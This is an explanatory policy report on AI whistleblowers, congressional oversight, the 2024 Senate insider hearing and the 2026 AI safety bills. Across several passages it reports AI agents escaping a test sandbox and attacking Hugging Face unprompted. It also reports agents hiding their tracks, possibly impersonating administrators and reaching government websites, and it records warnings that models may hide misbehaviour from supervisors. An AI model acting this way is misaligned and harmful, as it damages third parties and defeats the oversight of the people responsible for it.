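The Ombuds says Congress may receive, possess and use a company's proprietary information without restriction, but the engineer may not be free to send it. Federal trade-secret law excuses some confidential reports to officials about suspected lawbreaking, but it is less help to someone reporting a danger that may be legal. Federal contractors must tell staff that their right to blow the whistle to Congress overrides a nondisclosure agreement. Most modern private-sector whistleblower laws contain a similar provision, but those laws do not cover everyone.

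An employee can often warn Congress about a danger without revealing the company's secrets. For example, she can explain that no one is monitoring a model without saying how the company trained it. This is harder if she believes that a new training method makes a model more likely to deceive its testers, because an expert would want to know the method, which might be among the company's most valuable secrets. In that case, it would be safer for a committee to get the details from the company under an agreement about who may read them.

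Disclosing classified information is riskier, because the disclosure is protected only if it goes through lawful channels, and a patchwork of laws determines what those are. Every member of Congress may receive classified information, but aides need a security clearance. An engineer on a defence contract could therefore get into serious legal trouble by taking the usual route of telling an aide first. Her lawyer would have to find a cleared aide and a secure room before she described the problem.

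Classified material can also split an investigation, so that some members hear only part of an account and may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Republicans removed the House Intelligence Committee from the December interviews with Nvidia, saying the committee would hold a separate classified session. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, objected, and a Democratic spokesperson said the chairman had not yet formally requested one.

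Even a sympathetic committee cannot settle whether a source acted lawfully. In February 2026, commentators relied on Justice Department memoranda to accuse people who had given grand jury information to Grassley and the Senate Judiciary Committee of breaking the law. The sources had the support of Grassley, one of the Senate's most powerful chairmen, and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group, defended them in a statement that the committee republished (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Nonpartisan Whistleblower Advocacy Group Defends Grassley's Arctic Frost Whistleblowers* (2026)).

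### Regulators and state attorneys general

The engineer could also take her concern to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which accepts tips about violations of securities law, such as her company falsely telling investors that it monitored all its tests. She could submit a tip anonymously through a lawyer, and might receive a share of a large penalty. Awards can take a long time, and Grassley and Senator Elizabeth Warren have proposed a law to make the SEC process claims on time, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Grassley, Warren Seek to Strengthen SEC Whistleblower Program* (2025). The SEC keeps its investigations confidential and does not routinely pass tips to Congress, so lawmakers may hear of hers only if she sends them a copy.

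The Labor Department handles retaliation complaints under several statutes. Filing one would help an employee mainly after her company had punished her, and the company would learn her name because it has to answer the complaint. Investigators would examine how the company had treated her, so they could uphold her complaint without deciding whether the company's AI model was dangerous. Congress might learn from such a case that the company punishes critics, but little about the risk itself.

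State attorneys general can investigate the conduct directly. In early October, California's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents and invited anyone with information about similar incidents to contact his office (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general leads a 15-state effort to get information from OpenAI about the breach, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into several AI companies (Reuters, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*). Attorneys general can issue subpoenas without a congressional majority, which made the states an attractive alternative to Congress for insiders in 2026.

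What state attorneys general learn reaches Congress unevenly. In September, a bipartisan group of them wrote to congressional leaders urging regulation of large AI models, citing the recent security incidents and warnings from insiders. Lawmakers can see from such a letter that state officials are worried, but they don't get the evidence in an investigator's file. An engineer who wants Congress to see her evidence will probably have to send it there as well, and each additional recipient increases her risk of exposure.

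### What the new Congress is preparing

In January, Democrats who have had to rely on voluntary answers will gain subpoena power. Senator Ed Markey joked after the election about how many subpoenas they would issue, Lau and colleagues report. In the House, Robert Garcia will probably chair the Oversight Committee. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) reports that, under the committee's current rules, he would need only to consult the senior Republican before turning a voluntary request into a subpoena. Casar sits on that committee. If he keeps his seat and Garcia agrees, the committee could subpoena OpenAI for answers to the questions it left unanswered in August.

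AI safety will have to compete with other issues for lawmakers' attention. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers have promised to investigate, and in the last week of November most of its entries concerned Nvidia, its chief executive or chip exports to China. Garcia's stated priorities are corruption and the cost of living. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to lead the House Science Committee, names AI among her legislative priorities but plans to focus much of her oversight on Trump's cuts to research, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. Each House committee will set out its investigative priorities in a formal plan after the chamber adopts its rules in January.

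The change in Senate control may weaken some Republicans who have helped insiders. Grassley will lose the Judiciary chair, probably to Sheldon Whitehouse, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). Hawley will lose control of his subcommittee, and a Democrat will decide what happens to its inquiry into OpenAI. However, Wyden will chair the Finance Committee, and Sanders will probably lead the committee responsible for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

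The House also has a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, launched on 19 November by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Smalley (2026) observes in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of its 26 founding members besides the co-chairs are Republicans, a notable share given the White House's opposition to AI regulation. The caucus plans to bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief members after a serious incident. It also intends to develop bills and connect congressional offices with outside experts, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026).

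The caucus's five announced tasks do not include receiving disclosures from employees, and the caucus cannot compel anyone to attend. Its briefings could still help the engineer. If her company told members that its monitoring had worked, a co-chair who had heard her account would know to ask which test runs the monitoring covered. Casar, Himes and Lofgren are all members, so a concern raised with the caucus could quickly reach someone with a seat on a relevant committee.

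Several senators want to create a committee for AI. Ruben Gallego and Luján each asked for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September. John Hickenlooper revived the idea in November, when Schumer and Chris Van Hollen were competing to lead the Democrats. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers that would leave legislation to the existing committees, according to International Business Times' *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Schumer won on 1 December and has not taken a position.

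A dedicated committee would give the engineer an obvious place to take her concern, and its staff might understand her evidence without a long explanation. Its value would depend on whether the Senate gave it subpoena power, and Luján's letter did not specify its jurisdiction in detail. The existing committees also have reasons to resist it. Wyden wanted to see specifics, Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from it "makes no sense" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Incoming House chairs have lobbied against a similar panel in the House. Lawmakers had not decided on a new Senate committee by 4 December, according to the Associated Press, so for now her lawyer would have to choose which existing committee to call.

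## What did AI insiders tell the Senate in 2024?

Two years before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI insiders warned that the company fitted its safety work around its release dates. In the summer of 2024, seven senators and one representative wrote to OpenAI about such reports. That September, four people who had worked at leading AI companies or helped govern them testified before a Senate subcommittee. Newspapers had already reported much of their evidence, and what they said about commercial pressure has held up well. Congress has not enacted any of their main proposals.

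### Three letters to OpenAI

Four Democrats, Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, and the independent Angus King signed the first letter on 22 July. They were responding to press reports about a hack at OpenAI, the resignations of its safety leaders, its restrictive exit agreements and its hurried tests of a new model, GPT-4o. The letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), contained 12 questions on subjects including outside testing, protection against theft and employees' freedom to criticise the company.

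OpenAI replied on 31 July, nearly two weeks before the deadline. The senators had asked whether it would honour its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said it would, over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). But the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company was growing fast, so this could be far less than a fifth of the computing power it later had.

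Kwon also said that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former staff, unless the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. The senators had also asked about access to share sales. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so employees depended on sales that the company arranged, and it could punish critics by excluding them. In his reply, Kwon repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, but he did not address access to the sales or say whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity.

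Chuck Grassley wrote next, on 1 August. Whistleblowers had given his office a copy of their letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employment agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements, details of any SEC investigations, and records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. The whistleblowers alleged that staff needed OpenAI's consent before making such disclosures, and the records could have shown how the company used that power. But Grassley was then in the minority and could not compel an answer. An OpenAI spokesperson said publicly that its policy protected the right to report to any government agency, according to the Press Herald.

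A week later, Warren and Trahan (2024) followed up on OpenAI's answers to the five senators with more pointed questions. OpenAI had mentioned an anonymous hotline, so they asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board and whether anyone who used it had suffered for it. OpenAI had also cited its employee handbook, so they asked which document would prevail if the handbook allowed something that an employment agreement forbade. They also asked who could veto a release, and whether chief executive Sam Altman's outside investments gave him a reason to rush products out.

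OpenAI had already voided its non-disparagement terms in May, after the press exposed them, so the letters did not cause that change. They did lead the company to put its position in writing, which later questioners could test.

In a letter of 10 August 2026 from Representative Casar's office, House members returned to one of the unanswered questions, asking OpenAI whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk of an incident like the Hugging Face breach. The reply did not mention the two employees' emails. Because the members had asked about warnings directly, it is hard to excuse that omission by saying the question was narrower.

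### William Saunders on security and speed

On 17 September 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a hearing titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Richard Blumenthal chaired it, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Hawley said that earlier witnesses had been executives with money at stake, and that the insiders would let senators test those executives' promises. The four insiders testified under oath, and no company had a representative on the panel to dispute what they said.

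William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years on the research team that became Superalignment, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. His most serious factual claim in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) was that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The New York Times had reported in July 2024 on a hack at OpenAI, but Saunders's claim seems to have been new. He gave no dates and did not describe the flaws, so outsiders could not check his claim.

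Later events have not directly confirmed the claim. In September 2026 Casar wrote that OpenAI's own account of that summer's incidents revealed "significant security errors", including improper sandboxing. Those errors let AI agents out of a test environment, which is different from letting an employee steal a model, but both failures are consistent with Saunders's broader complaint that OpenAI did not make security a priority.

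Saunders told Blumenthal that this happened because OpenAI valued what it called research velocity and was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow its researchers down. He said the company would tell customers when a product would ship, then decide how much safety work to do in the time left. The Washington Post had already published similar complaints about GPT-4o, and OpenAI had denied cutting corners. The best later support for Saunders's account is the executives' replies to the two employees who complained about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach.

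Some of Saunders's evidence was second-hand. He told senators that OpenAI's o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but he had left the company seven months before it announced o1. He knew OpenAI's testing practices from working there, but he could only have learned about o1 from published results or other people.

Saunders thought it plausible that OpenAI or a rival could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in as little as three years. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. At the end of the hearing, he put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more. That period runs until September 2027, but a 10% forecast would not be proven wrong if nothing terrible happened by then.

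Saunders's more specific warnings are easier to judge. He said that advanced systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own and find new ways to hide misbehaviour from their supervisors. A month earlier, OpenAI whistleblowers had made the same point about cyberattacks to California's leaders in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being told to. According to Blumenthal, researchers found that agents had also used anonymity tools to hide their tracks on a website they had taken over, and may have tried to impersonate its administrators. The damage was far less than the catastrophe Saunders feared, but he had described the behaviour fairly accurately two years earlier.

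### Helen Toner on promises that are technically true

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when she and other directors dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Confidentiality obligations limited what she could tell the senators. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples that the press had already covered. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI employees had also raised concerns about whether the company fully kept its safety commitments before it launched GPT-4o, one day before a Google event.

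The India case is well supported. Warren and Trahan recounted in their letter that Microsoft first denied it, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters pressed the company. Toner, a former director, testified that she considered the incident typical.

Toner's most useful exchange was with Hawley, who read out Altman's earlier assurance that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing it. Hawley asked whether that was accurate, and Toner said it could be an accurate description of the company's activities. But a safety team might help design a product from the start, or it might receive the finished product a couple of weeks before launch and have to do its best. In either case, an executive could truthfully tell Congress that the company tested its models. To learn which had happened, a senator would have to ask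 when the safety team first saw the model and whether it could delay the release.

Toner said that many people in the leading companies expected human-level AI within 10 or 20 years and some within one to three, and that she did not know who was right. Blumenthal had already heard such estimates. Less than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Toner also told Senator Marsha Blackburn that AI agents were still "pretty basic" but that, as far as she knew, all the top companies were working on them.

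Toner also said that employees who warn of dangers that break no law lack clear protection. They would have to guess, for example, whether a safety problem was financial enough for the SEC to protect them for reporting it. Blumenthal called this a very important point.

### Margaret Mitchell on who gets promoted

Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, had worked at Microsoft and then founded Google's Ethical AI team. By 2024 she was at Hugging Face, but she testified in a personal capacity, mainly about incentives. Mitchell (2024) wrote in *Written Testimony* that Google gave raises and promotions to people who launched things. She told senators that people who prevented disasters had nothing to show for it, so those who worked on safety rose more slowly and seldom became leaders who could change the rules.

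At Google, Mitchell had responded by turning safety work into something a team could launch. She and her colleagues created model cards, documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Model cards were common across the industry by the time of the hearing, and Mitchell had been publishing criticisms of AI development for years, so little of this was secret. But senators could hear from her how a company might employ many safety specialists and still leave them out of its important decisions.

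Mitchell also described how little developers knew about the data they used. In 2015 she gave one of her own systems photographs of an oil depot explosion that had wounded dozens of people, and it produced a comment about how great the scene was. It did so because its training data had a cheerful tone. She asked Congress to fund research on how training data affects a model's behaviour and to require companies to document the data they use.

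That would help with some failures, but a documentation rule would need to cover training rewards too. Even a perfect description of a model's training text would not have revealed the faulty rewards that OpenAI admitted to in 2026.

Mitchell declined to predict AGI, saying she did not know what it meant for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. On whistleblowing, she said she had to teach herself when speaking up would break a nondisclosure agreement. She wanted an agency that employees could call with a hypothetical question before taking any risk.

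### David Evan Harris on voluntary rules

David Evan Harris worked on civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. He told the senators that neither team still existed. He argued that voluntary rules fail because a competitor can exploit a company's restraint. In 2018 Facebook reduced the number of viral videos it showed, and TikTok filled the gap. Facebook and Instagram then added their own short videos to win users back. This episode shows why a company might want a safety requirement to bind its rivals too, though one case cannot prove a general rule.

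Harris also knew how companies lobbied, because he had helped write two California bills on election deepfakes. He said that chief executives called for regulation in public while their lobbyists asked legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills on the day of the hearing, but a federal judge struck them down in 2025.

Harris expected realistic fake video, live audio fakes and personalised election disinformation by phone to spread next. Fabricated video has since become common in American campaigns. He said little about AGI and thought senators did not need to settle when it would arrive, because the researchers who feared extinction wanted much the same laws as he did on liability, licensing and labels for AI-generated material.

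He said that Hugging Face still hosted versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose training data Stanford researchers had found to contain images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell, another witness and the company's chief ethics scientist, replied that she had not known this.

### What became of the advice

In November 2024, senators were still trying to pass AI bills before the session ended, according to *Senators Hold Hearing on AI Fraud and Scams* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024). Most of those bills lapsed in January 2025. Members have since introduced new ones that overlap with what the witnesses wanted.

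| Request | Made by | What followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect employees who warn of lawful dangers | Saunders, Toner, Mitchell | Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025; Congress has not passed it |
| Require outside testing or audits | Saunders, Toner | Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill and the FRONTIER Act have not passed; Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
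| Make developers disclose safety information | Saunders, Toner, Mitchell | Trump revoked the order behind a proposed federal reporting rule; California and New York passed their own laws |
| Clarify who is liable for harm | Toner, Harris | Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced a bill in 2025; it is not law |
| Give the US AI Safety Institute more resources | Toner, Harris | The Trump administration renamed it and changed its priorities |
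| Label AI-generated material | Harris | Amy Klobuchar's bill to label AI-generated election ads lapsed |

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework for AI legislation already included licensing, an independent oversight body and transparency rules, so the resemblance between the testimony and the later bills does not show that the hearing produced them. Harris and Saunders endorsed parts of the framework at the hearing. The two senators' later bill, which would put testing under the Department of Energy, is narrower than the framework.

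Congress did pass one law on a harm that came up that day. The Take It Down Act of 2025 bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including those made with AI. But Ted Cruz and Klobuchar had introduced it in June 2024, three months before the hearing.

The record shows that the witnesses' views on whistleblower protection made an impression on Blumenthal, but it is harder to connect the witnesses with the bill that followed. Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn questioned them and later co-sponsored Grassley's bill, but none of the three senators asked about whistleblowers at the hearing. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, does not list Grassley among the questioners. The better-documented route to his bill began before the hearing, when whistleblowers gave him their SEC letter. He wrote to OpenAI about the letter within weeks and introduced his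 bill the following May.

Insiders' proposals got further in California, though indirectly. Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill 12 days after the hearing, then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, which informed the narrower law that took effect in January 2026. Harris had told the senators that licensing and registration would cost too much for a state to enforce, and the California law requires neither.

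## Did the September 2026 resignations change lawmakers' views?

On 8 September 2026, two years after the Senate heard from four AI insiders, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a series of social media posts that the people building AI thought it could kill everyone. His posts drew much more attention than the Senate hearing had, and within a day members of both parties were demanding action. But few lawmakers seem to have changed their minds about the risk, and the safety bills they promoted soon stalled.

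### What the researchers said

Coxon, who was 27, studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in 2023. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he believed it was more open about safety. He took his concerns to his bosses there and considered a safety role, but decided that even safety work would make him "complicit in the race". He left after four months and gave up his shares in the company, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

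In his posts on X, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that people in the industry believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press privately admitted they were afraid. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

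Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10%, though he thought current models posed relatively little risk. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reported that Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising advanced models, wrote that more senior people at AI companies tended to be more concerned. By 10 September two more safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, had announced they were resigning. "There are no adults in the room," Engels told NBC News, as Mint reported.

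The researchers' public warnings were almost all opinion and forecast, and they came without internal documents or evidence of a concealed incident. The basic fear was already familiar, since the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Coxon added a shorter timescale and a claim, which outsiders could not easily check, about what executives say in private.

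Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning a way to ensure that systems far more capable than people do what their developers intend. A committee could follow up on this claim more easily, since a senator could ask the company what it had instead of a plan and at what point it would stop if it still lacked one.

Anthropic did not dispute that the technology was dangerous. A spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and built its models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards. The spokesperson also said the industry should work together to pace the release of powerful models.

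### Who noticed, and who changed their mind

Members of Congress began responding the next day, 9 September. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Ted Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing his bill to require a kill switch, a means for people to shut an AI system down. Lori Trahan said it was past time for Congress to act. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, argued that regulation could let research continue "in a way that doesn't destroy us".

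Two senators with more influence over legislation also reacted that day. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said on *The View* that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". According to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026), Bernie Sanders wrote to his fellow senators to invite them to a private briefing on AI's dangers and pointed them to Coxon's post.

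By 11 September dozens of lawmakers, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. A group of House Democrats then asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a roughly six-week recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson did not agree.

Some members paid attention but were not persuaded. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of Lieu's bill, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" that would let AI flourish. The senior Democrat on one committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. This lawmaker still favoured a select committee on AI, partly because the member's staff would then not have to learn the subject.

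It is harder to find a lawmaker whose beliefs about the risk changed. Coxon's resignation gave Sanders a reason to summon his colleagues, but he had already been worried for months. In April he had hosted a panel of American and Chinese researchers on the existential risk from AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of it. He had also proposed legislation to pause AI development before Coxon resigned.

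In September 2025, Cruz published a "light-touch" plan for AI and a bill, the SANDBOX Act, to let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. With renewals, an exemption could last ten years, according to Transformer's *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*. A year later he was calling AI a "catastrophic risk" and negotiating a safety bill with a Democrat. But Cruz told *The View* that Coxon's thread had reminded him of a 2025 interview in which Elon Musk put the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10–20%, so he had already heard a similar warning from someone much more famous. The change seems to have been in how urgently he wanted to legislate, and he still opposed leaving AI to the states.

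President Trump rejected the warnings, and on 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "hoax". In the same post, which Solender quoted in a later article, he questioned why an industry's leaders would call for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also said China would do nothing to hold AI back, and predicted that AI and data centres would become the greatest engine of economic development ever. He had been milder the night before, when he denied downplaying the risks and said AI was "going to be more good than bad". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, publicly rejected Coxon's claim that AI could kill all humans, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

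Johnson agreed that AI needed guardrails but thought the companies should be responsible for safety. He told CNN that the United States would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into an emergency session. Mint reported that he planned to bring the companies into one room to work out a solution.

### The blocked bills and the accord

With an election approaching, two senators tried to pass safety bills by unanimous consent, which skips the recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Republicans blocked both attempts.

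John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, went first, on 16 September, with his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers of advanced models to build in a kill switch. The companies, not the government, would have controlled it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy said another study could mean more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

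Coxon told NBC on 13 September that a kill switch would probably work on many of today's systems, but that it might soon fail if a swarm of AI agents had already spread across the internet by hacking.

On 29 September, Mark Warner tried a more ambitious bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

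Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety but objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily or without both parties. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill did not yet have a number, which lends some support to his warning about haste.

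But Cruz had no finished alternative. For weeks he had been working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. On the morning of Warner's attempt, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated that a committee could not take up the bill until after the election.

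The two objections show what Paul and Cruz thought, but not how the full Senate would have voted. Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Democrat who helps lead a congressional AI caucus, believed several safety bills had enough support to pass and called the delay "very much a leadership issue". His claim went untested because congressional leaders did not schedule votes on the bills.

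Other members used the resignations to promote existing bills. Lieu pushed his kill-switch bill, Trahan and Jay Obernolte promoted their FRONTIER Act, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their testing programme. The main new bill was Sanders and Greg Casar's ban on superintelligence, which they unveiled on 23 September, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

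The House did act on one AI-related subject, the cost of electricity for data centres, which worried voters but was not among the things Coxon had warned about. It voted 417–3 to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have required state regulators only to consider making companies pay for new energy infrastructure. Most Senate Democrats dismissed the bill as optional, and it failed to advance despite a 57–43 vote in its favour, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

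The White House dealt with safety through the voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits, dedicated oversight teams and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. According to the accord, it might "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. When a reporter asked Trump why he trusted technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

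Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked the Senate that day whether companies preparing for the biggest stock market flotations in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Coxon had been more trusting in his NBC interview. He suggested that Congress should "insist and allow" the leading companies to regulate themselves while it worked on a longer-term framework, because he believed their leaders sincerely wanted to slow down. The accord included some of the self-regulation he had proposed, but the commitments Lau and colleagues describe do not include a slowdown.

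### How much of this was Coxon's doing?

The most direct evidence that Coxon influenced legislation concerns the bill that Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were negotiating. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that his resignation had largely motivated the bill. They also thought the bill was the only realistic chance of passing safety legislation before the election.

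These sources were anonymous, and the timing raises a doubt. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) appeared on 10 September, less than two days after Coxon's posts, and reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Three senators are unlikely to have negotiated a complicated bill from nothing in so little time. Coxon may have persuaded them to speed up work on ideas they already had.

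AI security incidents pushed lawmakers in the same direction. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and more disclosures followed Coxon's resignation. On 9 September Anthropic reported a fourth case of a model reaching outside systems, and later that month OpenAI revealed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites. Hawley and Blumenthal, at least, based their public argument on such incidents. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they wrote to congressional leaders.

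The incidents also seem to have influenced Coxon. Mint lists the Hugging Face attack among the events that changed his outlook before he quit. If so, the breach helped cause both his resignation and the alarm in Congress, and some of the effect people attribute to him would have happened anyway.

Company leaders added pressure. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Thune said he spoke to Klobuchar that night about a "path forward" on their bill. The essay may have kept the negotiations going, but it did not start them, since Gold had reported them two days earlier.

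The executives' influence is hard to separate from Coxon's. His posts may have affected when Amodei published. But Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, and its policy chief said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for just as long.

The companies had also been lobbying for federal rules since early summer. Altman toured Capitol Hill in June to promote OpenAI's proposals and met Johnson, Sanders and others, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Anthropic had its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Anthropic said it had been advocating the underlying proposals since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly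 Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The election made members keen to be seen responding to public worry about AI, but the House had only a few working days left before the vote when Coxon resigned. Semafor had also found in June that many Democrats would rather wait until they might control Congress. Warner, a former technology executive, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Coxon may have provided one, but many members could reasonably expect a better deal in January.

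The evidence that Coxon influenced lawmakers is strongest for what they paid attention to. Congress had known about the Hugging Face breach for seven weeks, but the calls for a special session and a delayed recess came only after his posts, and members named him when they explained their alarm. There is little evidence that he changed their beliefs, and the evidence that he affected legislation is mostly one unfinished bill and a renewed push for several older ones.

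### Coxon testifies in New York

Coxon does not appear to have testified to Congress or formally briefed members in the weeks after he resigned, though he may have spoken to some privately. Sanders cited his post in the invitation to the Senate briefing of 16 September, but the announced speakers did not include Coxon. They were the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Cotra could tell senators about the breach, but none of the announced speakers had recently worked on a frontier company's models.

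The New York City Council was quicker to invite Coxon himself. Its speaker, Julie Menin, urged AI whistleblowers to testify about a package of city bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon appeared at her request on 5 October and told the council that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. He said kill switches might help in the short term, but frontier development needed to slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified remotely.

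Unlike the senators in 2024, the council also questioned the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and Meta sent one too. SpaceX's AI unit did not appear, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

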